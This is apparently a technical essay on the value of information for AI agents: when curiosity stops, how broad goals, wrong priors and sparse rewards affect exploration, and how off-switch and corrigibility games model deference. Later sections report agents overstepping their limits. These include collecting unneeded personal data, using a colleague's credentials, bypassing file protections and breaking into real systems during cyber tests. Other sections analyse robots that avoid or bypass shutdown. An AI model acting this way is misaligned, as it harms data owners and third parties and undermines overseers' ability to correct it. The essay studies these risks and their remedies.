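*Pragmatic Curiosity* proposes a schedule that addresses this conflict by multiplying two numbers. The first is a typical ratio of expected cost to information gain among the available actions, which rises as information becomes scarce. The second is the remaining share of the agent's initial uncertainty, which falls towards zero as the agent learns.

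In the known standard game, the product puts a simple limit on what the agent will give up for one more play of action 2. The limit is the expected cost of that play multiplied by the share of uncertainty remaining:

| Losses so far | Most reward it would give up | Reward a play gives up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.24 |

The agent therefore stops after two straight losses. Its curiosity weight rises slowly in this game, from 5.3 to 8.8, but the information gain from each play shrinks faster. The schedule can also multiply the weight by a constant, and a larger constant would delay stopping but not prevent it. The agent's uncertainty about s again sets the limit, so a designer who chooses an s with endless detail will not get the same result.

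The schedule's inventors tested it on three monitoring tasks in which an agent took sensor readings before making a decision. The tasks were to find the source of a leak and send a response team, to do the same when mistakes were worse in some places than in others, and to choose which suspected sources to repair. The agent added the expected improvement in the decision from one more reading to β times the information gain. With β = 0, this sum is the one-step value of information.

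The best fixed curiosity weights for the three tasks were 0.1, 0 and 5, so extra curiosity did not help in the second task. In the first, the agent began with a strong belief in the wrong location, and the schedule did much better than the one-step rule. The third, a repair task, required many readings of weak sources that were unlikely to be active but would do serious damage if they were. A single reading would seldom change the repair plan, so a high curiosity weight probably helped by keeping the agent looking until it had enough readings to change the plan. Across the settings tested, the schedule came within 5% of the best result 44% of the time, compared with 20% for fixed weights, but a high fixed weight did better than the schedule on the repair task.

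## Long horizons and broad goals

The value of perfect information limits how much a task-driven agent explores. This limit is low in a short game with small rewards, but it rises with the length of the task, the size of the rewards and the number of decisions that depend on the same fact, and for some goals it is infinite.

### More rounds to use the answer

In the known standard game, perfect information is worth 0.05 per round. If the game goes on forever with discount factor γ, the total is 0.05/(1 − γ). Suppose the agent can buy demonstrations of action 2 for 0.1 each before the first round. The third column gives the satiation bound, and the last gives the average number of demonstrations the agent buys under the best plan.

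| Discount factor γ | Value of perfect information | Limit on expected purchases | Average purchases under the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 5 | 50 | 7 |
| 0.999 | 50 | 500 | 11 |
| 0.9999 | 500 | 5,000 | 15 |

The limit grows tenfold from each row to the next, but the agent requests only about four or five more demonstrations. Each result multiplies or divides the odds by 3, so a few more results make a mistake ten times less likely, which offsets the higher stakes.

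The number of observations worth buying grows faster with the horizon when the unknown is a continuous quantity. In the earlier example, the average reward of action 2 could be any number and the alternative always gives 0. If the agent has to order all its observations in advance at 0.1 each, it should buy 13 when 100 rounds follow and about 140 when 10,000 follow. A hundred times as many rounds therefore justifies about ten times as many observations.

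The immediate reward an agent will give up for one observation can grow in proportion to the horizon. Edwards and colleagues prove that if any observation has a positive one-step value, then with a long enough horizon the knowledge gradient picks the action with the highest such value, however low its immediate reward. After one win on action 2, the information from another play is worth 0.045 per later round. With γ = 0.9, the agent would give up at most 0.4 in immediate reward for that play. With γ = 0.999, it would give up nearly 45, though the maximum reward per round is 1.

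### One answer for many decisions

A fact can be used any number of times. If 1,000 copies of a program each play the known standard game with γ = 0.99 and share what they learn, perfect information is worth 5,000 to them in total, but finding out the type of action 2 takes no more demonstrations than it would for one copy.

The effect is stronger if the agent can choose how many copies to run. Suppose each copy costs 0.52 to run for one round. An uninformed agent runs none, because it expects a reward of only 0.5 from each. An agent that first learns the truth runs copies only if action 2 is good, for an average profit of 0.2 × 0.23 = 0.046 per copy. A report that reveals the truth and costs 5 is therefore worth buying if the agent can run at least 109 copies, and every further copy adds to the expected profit.

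The economist Robert Wilson found this pattern in the theory of the firm. His *Informational Economies of Scale* (1975) gives examples in which physical production has no economies of scale, but the chance to buy technological information creates them. Better information justifies a larger operation, which in turn justifies buying still better information. When the firm adjusts both, the best scale has no upper limit. An agent with a goal like "earn as much as possible" can expand in the same way, and its demand for information grows as it does.

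### Rewards without a ceiling

The value of perfect information can also be infinite when the expected reward without it is modest. Suppose an agent may open only one vault in an endless row, exactly one of which is full. Vault k is full with probability 1/2ᵏ, and if full it holds a reward of 2ᵏ. Whichever vault the agent picks, its expected reward is 1. If it could learn which vault was full before choosing, its expected reward would be 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite. An agent that maximizes expected reward would therefore give up any finite amount of reward to find out.

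A ceiling on rewards limits the value of information. If the row ends at vault 40, which would hold about a trillion, perfect information is worth only 39. If the return always lies between 0 and some maximum B, no information can be worth more than B. An agent whose goal has no natural maximum lacks this limit unless its designers add a ceiling.

### Information as a means to almost any goal

Some researchers argue that capable agents will want information whatever their goals are. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that goal-seeking systems will be driven to model and improve themselves, protect themselves and acquire resources. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) calls such aims *convergent instrumental values*, meaning they help with a wide range of final goals. One of them is cognitive enhancement, because better reasoning leads to better decisions. Bostrom expects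 agents to value many kinds of information for the same reason.

Bostrom also sets out exceptions. An agent with reliable expert advice may need little knowledge of its own, and acquiring or storing knowledge may take more resources than the knowledge is worth. The sea squirt larva, for example, swims around until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. In Bostrom's view, the case for seeking more intelligence is strongest for an agent that has fairly unbounded goals and could shape the future by becoming the first superintelligence.

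In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow objects that something can be useful without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people with their goals, yet few try to become billionaires, because it would take a long time and they would probably fail. Gallow's other example is an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to develop technology or improve its mind would only delay the delivery.

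Gallow then models an agent with randomly chosen desires and asks which choices it is more likely to make than if it chose at random. The agent is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires or keep more options open later. It has no general bias towards cognitive enhancement or acquiring resources.

Gallow's distinction between having and pursuing seems right, and the value of information already includes it, since an agent should seek a fact only if it is worth more than the time and resources needed to get it. But the result about random desires is weak evidence about the agents that companies want to build, because their tasks are far from a random sample. Delivering milk is a short, narrow task, and information can be worth much more in a larger project. Suppose a fact has a one-in-10,000 chance of improving a project's outcome by 1%. The fact is worth a tenth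 of a cent if the project is worth $1,000, and $10,000 if the project is worth $10 billion, so an agent running the larger project could justify investigating many unlikely leads.

### The agent that keeps checking

Even an agent with a modest goal may keep seeking information. Bostrom describes an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that all of them meet the specifications. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, summarizes a version with ten paperclips, in which becoming more certain is always worth more to the agent than doing nothing.

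Suppose success is worth a billion units of effort and the agent thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that it has failed. A perfect check, followed by a repair if necessary, is worth up to 1,000 units. A check that catches nine out of ten mistakes is worth about 900. If it finds nothing, the remaining doubt is about one in 10 million, so a second independent check of the same quality is worth 90, a third 9, and a fourth 0.9. If each check takes 1 unit of effort, the agent runs three and stops. If success were worth a trillion units, it would run six.

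Bostrom states that the agent keeps checking endlessly only if doing so has no relevant drawback and no other action has a higher expected utility. An agent with nothing else to do and no reason to save effort meets both conditions.

The calculation also assumes that each check can catch mistakes that the previous ones missed. If the agent's only camera is faulty, looking through it again won't help. If the chance of such a fault is one in 10 million, the agent would give up as much as 100 units for an independent instrument. Checking a few paperclips could therefore lead the agent to acquire equipment and computing power.

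Bounded utility does not solve this problem. The paperclip goal is already bounded, because success is worth 1 and failure 0. If effort does not reduce the return, any increase in the probability of success, however small, is an improvement. A bound helps with the vaults, where the rewards themselves grow without limit. It helps with checking only if effort also reduces the return, because the bound then limits how much effort is worthwhile.

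*Superintelligence 12* suggests three other ways to discourage large investments: risk-averse preferences, short time horizons and goals that take few resources to fulfill. If the paperclip agent loses nothing by making more effort, risk aversion makes no difference, because there are only two outcomes and an agent at any level of risk aversion prefers whatever makes success more likely.

A deadline limits how long gathering information is useful to an agent. If the agent's return depends only on how many paperclips exist at noon, nothing it learns after noon can change that return, though it may still check frantically until then. Discounting is a weaker limit, as Bostrom points out about collecting resources. A discount factor shrinks the present value of a distant gain, but it also shrinks the present value of what the agent gives up to obtain it, so pursuing the gain can remain worthwhile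 at any date.

Checking can use electricity, cause wear and take time from other work. The agent will stop checking if these losses count toward its return and are large enough to matter. For the agent delivering milk, delay lowers the return only until the milk arrives, so after that something else has to make checking unattractive.

*Satisficing*, or accepting a result that is good enough, is another possible answer. The designers could ask for a 99.9% probability of success instead of the highest possible one. *A Little Puzzle about Termination* raises the problem that a machine could never be fully certain that it had reached 99.9%, or certain of that certainty, and so on. This regress arises if the threshold refers to some fact that the agent has to verify, but a program can avoid it by comparing its own current estimate with 0.999 and stopping once the estimate is that high.

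A different weakness of satisficing is that it allows the agent to stop at the threshold but doesn't require it to, so a plan with a thousand extra checks is also acceptable. To rule out the extra checks, designers would also have to tell the agent to choose the plan that uses the least effort, or to shut down once it reaches the threshold.

### Which facts an agent has reason to observe

Designers can sometimes identify irrelevant information before they build an agent. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses a *causal influence diagram*, a map of a decision with arrows from causes to effects. One node represents the agent's decision and at least one represents its reward, or utility. Arrows into the decision come from whatever the agent can observe before it chooses.

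In one of their examples, a university uses a program to predict applicants' grades. The program's decision is the predicted grade, and its reward is the prediction's accuracy. It can observe each applicant's high school and gender. Among these imaginary students, race affects which high school a student attends, which affects the quality of their education, which affects their actual grade. Gender has no effect on the grade.

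To test whether a fact can have value, the designers add an arrow from that fact to the decision, if there isn't one already. They then ask whether the fact could still provide information about the reward, given the decision and everything else the agent observes:

- High school passes, because it provides information about education and therefore about the actual grade.
- Gender fails, because nothing connects it to the actual grade.
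- Race fails while the program can see the high school, because race provides information about the grade only through the school.
- If the designers hide the high school, race passes, because it now provides information that the program lacks.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a fact fails the test, it has no value of information, whatever the probabilities and rewards. If a fact passes, at least one set of probabilities and rewards makes it valuable. An earlier version, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), calls a positive value of information an *observation incentive*.

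Information can pass the test and still have no value. In the known standard game, a demonstration passes because the type of action 2 affects both the demonstration and the reward, but with the game's actual numbers a single demonstration is worth nothing. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't measure how strong an incentive is. Television static fails the test whatever the numbers are, as long as nothing connects it to the reward.

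Broad goals make the test less useful for limiting what an agent seeks. Many facts fail the test if the reward is the accuracy of one prediction, but few fail if it is a company's profit over 30 years, because employees' health, competitors' plans and next year's elections probably all have paths to that profit. The test also covers only a single decision and facts that the decision doesn't affect, whereas an exploring agent makes at least two decisions, one to obtain the information and another to use it.

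### Small appetites and harmful methods

A limit on how much return an agent will give up for information doesn't limit the harm it may do to get that information, because harm to others counts only if it lowers the agent's own return. In the 100-round game with a fee of 0.1 per demonstration, the best plan adds about 4.1 to the agent's expected return after fees. If the agent could instead learn the type of action 2 by reading someone's private file, and doing so lowered its return by only 0.01, it would gain 4.99 overall. It would therefore read the file even if this did a million units of harm to the file's owner.

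The agent in this example needs only one fact and stops looking once it has it. An expected penalty of 1 for reading the file would be enough to make it buy demonstrations instead. If the penalty applies only when someone notices, which happens 1% of the time, it would have to be 100 to have the same effect.

Influence diagrams show the same gap. Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an *instrumental control incentive* over a variable if influencing that variable can raise the agent's reward. This requires a path from the decision through the variable to the reward. If the file owner's privacy has no path to the reward, the agent has no incentive either to violate it for its own sake or to protect it. Everitt and colleagues note that every optimal policy might still affect such a variable as a side effect.

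One proposal for a content recommender is to remove a harmful incentive by changing the objective. A system rewarded for actual clicks may benefit from making its users more emotional, if that makes their clicks easier to predict. The proposal would instead reward the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of each user's original preferences, so changing a user's opinions would earn it no extra reward. A similar change could remove the benefit of prying, but only in the forms that designers anticipate.

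### Agents that collect more than their task needs

Current language-model agents often collect information that their task doesn't require. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyPeek*, tested ten models on 1,182 harmless tasks in areas such as healthcare, finance and customer support. Nobody pressured or tricked the agents, and every task could be completed with a minimum scope of information. For example, an agent that needed two laboratory results could request only those two fields or the patient's entire record, which included a national ID number and home address.

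All ten agents collected personal data beyond the minimum. The smallest Llama model did so in 6.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 52%. Models that completed more tasks also tended to collect more unnecessary data, with a rank correlation of 0.82. With only ten models, this correlation could reflect differences in training between companies as well as differences in ability. GPT-5.1 had the second-highest completion rate but went beyond the minimum in only 21% of cases.

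One would expect a task-driven agent to behave this way when extra data is free because, by Good's theorem, it has no reason to refuse. The behavior may also be a habit of requesting everything without estimating what the data is worth, and the study can't distinguish the two explanations. The study's standard is also stricter than the value of information, because Zhang and colleagues exclude data useful only for confirmation or context, which a cautious agent might reasonably expect to improve its answer slightly.

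Zhang and colleagues instructed five of the models to avoid unnecessary data. The rate fell from 21% to 12% for GPT-5.1 and from 48% to 36% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it stayed above half its original level for all five. They also recommend restricting which fields and files an agent can reach, a measure that doesn't depend on the agent's judgment of what it needs.

Other studies look at the actions agents take to finish a task. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) calls actions "overeager" if they make sense for the goal but the user never authorized them. In one of its examples, three of four coding agents deleted an old configuration file that the user might have wanted to keep.

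Such behavior seems uncommon in ordinary sessions. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took 100 real coding sessions and had another model continue each one into a situation that could lead the agent to overstep. They tested three recent models in three such situations, for 900 trials. Each model's average overreach score was between 1.4 and 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 10, and about seven in ten trials got the lowest score. When an agent's own login failed and a colleague's was in a nearby file, the agent used the colleague's in 1 to 6 of 100 trials, depending on the model.

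Instructions had mixed effects here too. When the project's instructions explicitly prohibited bypassing file protections, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped doing it entirely, but Kimi K3 sometimes continued.

The most serious recent cases involved agents looking for a single piece of information. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model's task was to retrieve a secret from a target machine. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. None of the prompts specified which systems were off limits or where the model could search.

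Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task. It attributed the harm partly to recklessness, meaning a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could hurt others, and partly to biased reasoning about whether the systems were real. The incidents don't test the theory directly, because these models weren't calculating the value of information, but they show that an agent can do serious damage while looking for one narrowly defined fact.

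The models also differed in how strongly they responded to signs of harm. When Anthropic replayed parts of one incident with added clues that the attack was unauthorized, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Claude Mythos 5 mostly continued when the researchers made it clearer that its surroundings were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of its incident, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. All of these models had instructions to carry out a cyberattack and lacked the safeguards of the released versions, so the rates are a poor guide to everyday use.

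## Wrong priors and wrong models

An agent calculates the value of perfect information from its own beliefs. If those beliefs are wrong, it may stop before it learns anything useful, or explore forever while always expecting to finish soon. Enough evidence can correct a prior that gives the truth too little probability. But if the agent's model is *misspecified*, meaning that the truth isn't among its hypotheses, no evidence can lead the agent to the truth.

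### A belief the agent never tests

Suppose the agent in the known standard game is 99% sure that playing action 2 even once will end all rewards forever. With γ = 0.9, playing action 1 forever is worth 5. Trying action 2 is worth at most 0.01 × 7.5 = 0.075, so the agent never tries it. Action 1 gives the same reward whether or not the belief is true, so the agent stays 99% sure however long it plays.

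Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that a prior can hold AIXI to almost any behavior in this way:

1. Take a prior that covers every computable environment, and any policy a computer can follow, however foolish.
2. Add one more environment. It behaves exactly as the original prior predicts while the agent follows the policy, and gives zero reward forever after the first departure.
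3. Give the new environment a weight of 1/(1 + ε) and the original prior the rest. With ε = 0.01, the new environment has a probability of about 99%.
4. While the agent follows the policy, the new environment and the original prior make identical predictions, so these weights never change.
5. If the highest possible return is 1, departing from the policy is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), or 0.0099. The agent therefore obeys as long as it expects more than 0.01 from the policy.

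Leike and Hutter call this a *dogmatic prior*. It still assigns some probability to the true environment. If a program only predicts a computable sequence, replacing one such prior with another adds a limited number of errors. An agent that acts has no comparable guarantee, because its actions determine which of its mistakes it can discover. Leike later extended the theorem to more general classes of environment.

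No designer would choose these weights. Milder versions seem possible in practice, for example when a language-model agent relies on a false note it saved earlier.

### Overconfident networks

A neural network's approximate posterior can be overconfident, which also makes an agent stop too early. With γ = 0.99, the Bayes-optimal agent in the known standard game gives up on action 2 once the odds that it is good fall below about 1 to 34, which happens when losses outnumber wins by two. Suppose a network counts every result twice, so that a loss divides the odds by 9 instead of 3. One loss then takes the odds from 1 to 4 down to 1 to 36, and an agent with the same cutoff gives up. Its chance of abandoning a good action 2 rises from 1 in 9 to 1 in 3.

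*Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) analyzes Thompson sampling with a trained sequence model. Its regret bound includes a loss per round for an imperfect model that doesn't shrink as the agent plays more rounds. The paper argues that this loss can actually occur and isn't just an artifact of the proof, because Thompson sampling can neglect the best action if its prior gives that action too low a probability of being best. Standard guarantees avoid the problem by assuming vague priors, which make the agent explore every action enough.

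### What a poor prior costs

Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, studied a problem with two actions and two hypotheses, where the true hypothesis has prior probability p. They showed that worst-case regret over T rounds grows like √(T/p) when p is small and like √((1 − p)T) when p is close to 1. Lowering p from 1/100 to 1/10,000 therefore multiplies worst-case regret by ten. In their hard example for small p, one action wins half the time and the other wins with probability 1/2 + Δ or 1/2 − Δ. With p = 0.2 and ten rounds, their formula sets Δ to 1/4, which gives exactly the known standard game with a good action 2.

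The proof relies on the fact that, under Bayes' rule, 1 divided by the posterior probability of the truth stays constant on average if the truth is among the hypotheses. In the game with a good action 2, this number starts at 5. A win, with probability 3/4, lowers it to 7/3, and a loss raises it to 13, so the average is still 5. The probability of the truth therefore has at most a one-in-ten chance of ever falling to a tenth of its starting value. This guarantee does not apply to a misspecified agent, whose hypotheses do not include the truth.

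Liu and Li conclude that Thompson sampling can explore too little in general. They suggest modifying it to depend less on the prior, but leave open whether a modified version could still benefit from a good prior.

Small errors in the prior do much less damage on average. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, consider tasks drawn at random from a true prior. Over H rounds, they prove that using a wrong prior changes the expected reward of Thompson sampling by at most

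2H² · B · d

Here B is the largest possible gap between the average rewards of two actions, and d is the *total-variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two priors assign to any single event. A similar bound holds for a version of the knowledge gradient that uses random sampling.

If the agent's prior for a good action 2 is 0.201 instead of 0.2, then d is 0.001 and B is 1/4. The bound is 0.05 for ten rounds, 5 for a hundred and 500 for a thousand. The last bound is useless, because no agent could lose more than 250 in a thousand rounds. Simchowitz and colleagues show that the factor H² is unavoidable in the worst case.

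An agent that plans exactly has a better guarantee. In any one world, one policy can beat another by at most HB, so changing the prior can shift the expected difference between two policies by at most 2HB · d. The agent's expected loss from the wrong prior is therefore at most 0.5 over a thousand rounds.

*Thompson Sampling Algorithm for Stochastic Games* (2026) reports simulations with four families of prior. Regret grew more slowly than time with all four, though some priors made early results more variable. A prior with the wrong shape probably does less harm than one that gives the truth almost no probability.

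### Certain of the wrong answer

Robert Berk proved in 1966 that when none of an agent's hypotheses is true and the agent passively watches independent results, it ends up believing whichever hypothesis has the smallest *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from the truth. This divergence is the average evidence per observation favoring the truth over the hypothesis.

Suppose action 2 wins 55% of the time, but the agent considers only win rates of 75% and 25%. A typical run of 100 demonstrations contains 55 wins and 45 losses, which moves the odds in favor of "good" from 1:4 to nearly 15,000:1. The agent is then almost certain of something false, and assigns almost no value to more information about action 2.

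In the original game this does no harm, because 55% is better than action 1's 50%. If action 1 instead won 60% of the time, the agent would choose action 2 and lose 0.05 per round forever.

### A seller who never stops experimenting

When an agent's actions determine what it observes, its beliefs may never settle. *Learning in mis-specified models and the possibility of cycles* (Nyarko, 1991) gives an early example, in which a seller can charge a high or a low price. The seller wrongly assumes that customers are equally sensitive to price changes at every price. Demand seems insensitive at the low price, so the seller raises the price. Demand then seems sensitive, so the seller lowers it again.

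*Active learning with a misspecified prior* (Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack, 2017) adds a middle price from which the seller learns nothing. The seller considers two hypotheses, both false. The table gives profit per unit of time, relative to a baseline.

| Price | Expected if demand is insensitive | Expected if demand is sensitive | True average |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | −3 | −1.3 |
| Middle | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |
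| Low | −3 | 1 | −1.3 |

1. A seller who is fairly sure that demand is insensitive charges the high price and expects a profit of 1.
2. The true average of −1.3 is closer to −3 than to 1, so the evidence favors the other hypothesis.
3. If the seller becomes fairly sure of that one and switches to the low price, the evidence reverses direction.
4. Between these extremes, the seller has to choose between experimenting and the uninformative middle price. At fifty-fifty, the middle price has an expected profit of 0 and either experiment has −1, but knowing the truth would be worth 1 per unit of time from then on.

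An impatient seller eventually settles on the middle price, while a patient one keeps experimenting and cycles forever. Sellers are impatient in this sense if their discount rate is above 6/σ², where σ measures the noise in profits. With σ = 10, the threshold is 6% per unit of time. The patient seller averages −1.3 and the impatient one ends up with −0.3, so planning ahead for information makes the seller permanently worse off.

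Whenever the seller is undecided, the limit from perfect information still applies to the amount it expects to give up before finding the answer. But it never finds the answer. The same limit applies again each time its beliefs return to the middle, and the total it actually gives up has no limit.

Cycles require particular conditions. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that beliefs settle if one hypothesis is closer to the truth at every price. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2021) prove convergence in certain models with continuous states and actions, where a single number summarizes the agent's beliefs. Wherever learning does settle, the agent's action must be best given its beliefs, and those beliefs must be the closest available fit to the data that the action produces. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021) describe this consistency condition in *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning*.

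Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, classify what Thompson sampling does with two hypotheses that recommend different actions.

| What the data favor | Long-run belief | Average regret per round |
|---|---|---|
| Whichever hypothesis recommended the action | Settles on one, partly by luck | Zero or the full gap between the actions |
| The same hypothesis under both actions | Settles on that one | Zero if it recommends the better action, otherwise the full gap |
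| Whichever hypothesis did not recommend the action | Never settles | Part of the gap, forever |

In Dai and colleagues' version of the pricing problem, a seller who underestimates customers' sensitivity to price can cycle forever, while one who overestimates it eventually settles on a single price, possibly the wrong one. They also find that, under mild symmetry assumptions, cycling among all the hypotheses becomes harder to sustain as their number grows. Settling on a wrong answer may therefore be the more common problem for agents with many hypotheses.

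### Noise mistaken for ignorance

An agent can also keep exploring because it mistakes noise for something it could learn. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives 0.4 on average, with noise of standard deviation 1. After 10,000 tries of the second action, the agent's estimate of its average reward should be accurate to within about 0.01, so perfect information about that average is worth practically nothing.

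But suppose the agent estimates its uncertainty from how much the rewards vary, and treats the whole spread of 1 as uncertainty about the average. Perfect information then seems to be worth 0.35 per later round, no matter how many rewards the agent has seen. With γ = 0.9, this adds up to about 3.2, so an agent that weighs it against the immediate loss of 0.1 plays the worse action forever. Judging information by its task value keeps an agent from chasing irrelevant noise, but the agent can still mistake noise in the reward for uncertainty about the average.

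### Repairs and their effect on stopping

A *tempered posterior* gives each observation less weight than Bayes' rule does. If a network counts every result twice, halving the weight corrects the error exactly. If the beliefs are already accurate, halving the weight makes the agent explore longer than it should. With γ = 0.99 and the same cutoff as before, the agent gives up on action 2 when losses lead by four instead of two. It abandons action 2 only 1 time in 81 when the action is good, but plays it eight times on average, instead of four, when the action is bad.

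The tempered agent still stops exploring eventually, so its drive for information can still be satisfied. Tempering does not correct a dogmatic prior, because the agent collects no evidence about the action that the prior leads it to avoid. If the model is misspecified, tempering only delays the same wrong conclusion.

A *model check* compares the agent's predictions with what actually happens. It would expose the error in the demonstration example, because an action that wins three times in four would produce 55 or fewer wins in 100 plays only about 1 time in 100,000. Bayes' rule alone would not expose the error, because it only compares the agent's hypotheses with each other. Fudenberg and colleagues note that no sequence of profits strictly contradicts their seller's model. They suggest reading their result as a prediction of what happens before the seller runs a model check.

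A dogmatic agent passes every check because its predictions about the actions it takes are accurate. A failed check can also restart exploration, since new hypotheses make new information worth gathering. The original limit doesn't restrict how often this can happen.

*Forced exploration* makes the agent try other actions at random, whatever it believes. Leike and Hutter mention extra exploration as a remedy for bad priors, along with optimism about unfamiliar actions. An agent that plays action 2 in one round out of 100 will discover that a dogmatic fear is unfounded. But if action 2 is merely bad, the agent loses about 2,500 over a million rounds, and the loss keeps growing. If the feared disaster is real, the agent causes it, as in Cohen and colleagues' theorem. Forced exploration also doesn't help the patient seller, who already experiments too much.

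Simchowitz and colleagues instead improve the prior. Their agent spends several early tasks exploring to estimate how tasks vary, then uses that estimate as its prior for later tasks. This works only if the later tasks resemble the early ones.

### When a robot stops asking people

A machine that consults people because their answers are valuable will stop when it estimates that it has enough information. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot designed to maximize what a person values, but uncertain what that is. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch the robot off. If the person always decides correctly, proposing is never worse than acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the same reasoning applies to free information.

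Suppose the robot assigns a 0.9 probability to an action being worth 10 to the person and a 0.1 probability to it being worth −40. Acting immediately is worth 5 on average. Proposing the action first is worth 9 on average, because the person would block it in the bad case. The robot's incentive to ask is the difference, 4, which equals the value of perfect information.

| Probability that the action is good | Acting immediately | Asking first | Incentive to ask |
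|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| 0.99 | 9.5 | 9.9 | 0.4 |
| 0.999 | 9.95 | 9.99 | 0.04 |

If asking takes up time worth 0.5, the robot asks in the first case but not in the other two. Even when asking takes no time, the robot may bypass a person who makes mistakes. If the person makes the wrong decision 5% of the time, asking in the second case is worth only 9.385, less than acting immediately. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider it reasonable to bypass some people, such as a toddler alone in a self-driving car. According to *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), a robot may avoid shutdown even with a perfectly rational person if the two have different information.

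The danger is greater if the robot's model is wrong. Suppose the action is really worth −40, but the robot is 99% sure it is good. The robot values asking at 0.4, although asking would spare the person a loss of 40. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) finds that a robot obeys less than it should if its model omits some features that matter to people, and that adding irrelevant features makes it obey more. The paper recommends erring on the side of obedience for now.

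*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a single programming error can remove the incentive. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 or −50, with equal chances, depending on the person's preferences. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the robot value the risky action at 2 or 54 instead. The faulty robot prefers the risky action whatever the person wants, so information about the person's preferences is worth nothing to it.

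In 5% of games, this robot causes a loss of 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the person loses on average whatever they do. Adding a shutdown button doesn't help, even though shutdown is worth 0, because the faulty robot has no incentive to obey it. If designers hard-code obedience to the button, the person can order the safe action and shut down any robot that disobeys, for an average of 0.9. But if the robot can take a route that avoids the button, the faulty robot takes it, and the average is negative again.

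Model checks can fail here too. In another of Carey's examples, the robot can't distinguish a good action from a bad one. It correctly predicts that the person will choose "the action", so it passes the check, but it then performs the bad version every time.

Making the robot less certain would keep it asking for longer, but in simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the correct posterior. Extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more steeply when it had more actions to choose from.

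The *fully updated deference* objection is that the robot will stop asking questions even if nothing goes wrong with its reasoning. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as a response by Eliezer Yudkowsky's organization, MIRI, to Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. In the post's example, an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favorite color has a reason to ask about the color but not about the paperclips.

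Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* makes the argument with a robot that considers two accounts of what people want equally likely. A compromise between them would score 0.3 on the correct account, and people left to themselves after a shutdown would score 0.6. With only these options, the robot would accept shutdown. But it would prefer to avoid shutdown if it could then study people until it knew the correct account and score 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a similar possibility, since in their game the robot can learn only from the person's decision.

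*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that observing a single choice can't fully reveal a person's goal if the choice is also optimal for a different goal. Someone who picks tea over coffee may want only tea or may like both equally. If these two possibilities are equally likely at first, seeing the person pick tea once raises the probability of "only tea" to just two-thirds. Observing more choices would reduce the doubt, and with it the value of asking the person what they want.

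Defenders of the approach reply that if people's real values are among the robot's hypotheses, the 1 is real, and shutting the robot down would be a loss for people as well. The objection then reduces to the problem of a wrong prior. This seems correct, but defenders who say it concede much of what critics care about. Critics want a robot that accepts correction because nobody yet knows how to specify a prior that leads to the right values. For cases where the prior is wrong, Carey recommends a small, separately verified shutdown module that can override the robot, along with incentives for the robot to leave it in place. The override would work even if the robot assigned no value to what people told it.

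## Sparse rewards

An agent whose prior gives too little weight to the truth may never look for it. This is common when rewards are *sparse*, meaning that the agent gets none until it completes a long or unlikely sequence of actions. Without some idea of where reward might be, the agent can't tell how any observation would change its choices, so it puts no value on observations and may never find the reward.

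### A hundred doors

Suppose an agent faces 100 closed doors and loses c units of reward for each one it opens. There is a 0.5 probability that one door hides a reward of 1, with every door equally likely, and otherwise there is no reward. The first door therefore has a 0.005 probability of hiding the reward, so opening it has an expected reward of 0.005 before subtracting c. If c is greater than 0.005, an agent that looks only one step ahead won't open any doors.

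An agent that plans the whole search does a little better. If the prize exists, the agent opens 50.5 doors on average before finding it. If not, it opens all 100. The overall average is 75.25 doors for an expected prize of 0.5, so the search is worthwhile if the penalty per door is at most 0.5/75.25, or about 0.0066. The one-step agent stops too soon because it ignores how each empty door raises the chance that the next one has the prize. After k empty doors that chance is 1/(200 − k), which rises from 1/200 at the start to 1/101 at the last door. If the search is worth starting, it is therefore worth continuing until the agent finds the prize or has opened every door.

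Perfect information is worth 0.5 here, so the satiation bound is 0.5/c doors. At the break-even cost, the bound is 75.25 doors, which equals the number the agent expects to open. The bound is usually loose, but it is tight here because a complete search gives the agent everything that perfect information would.

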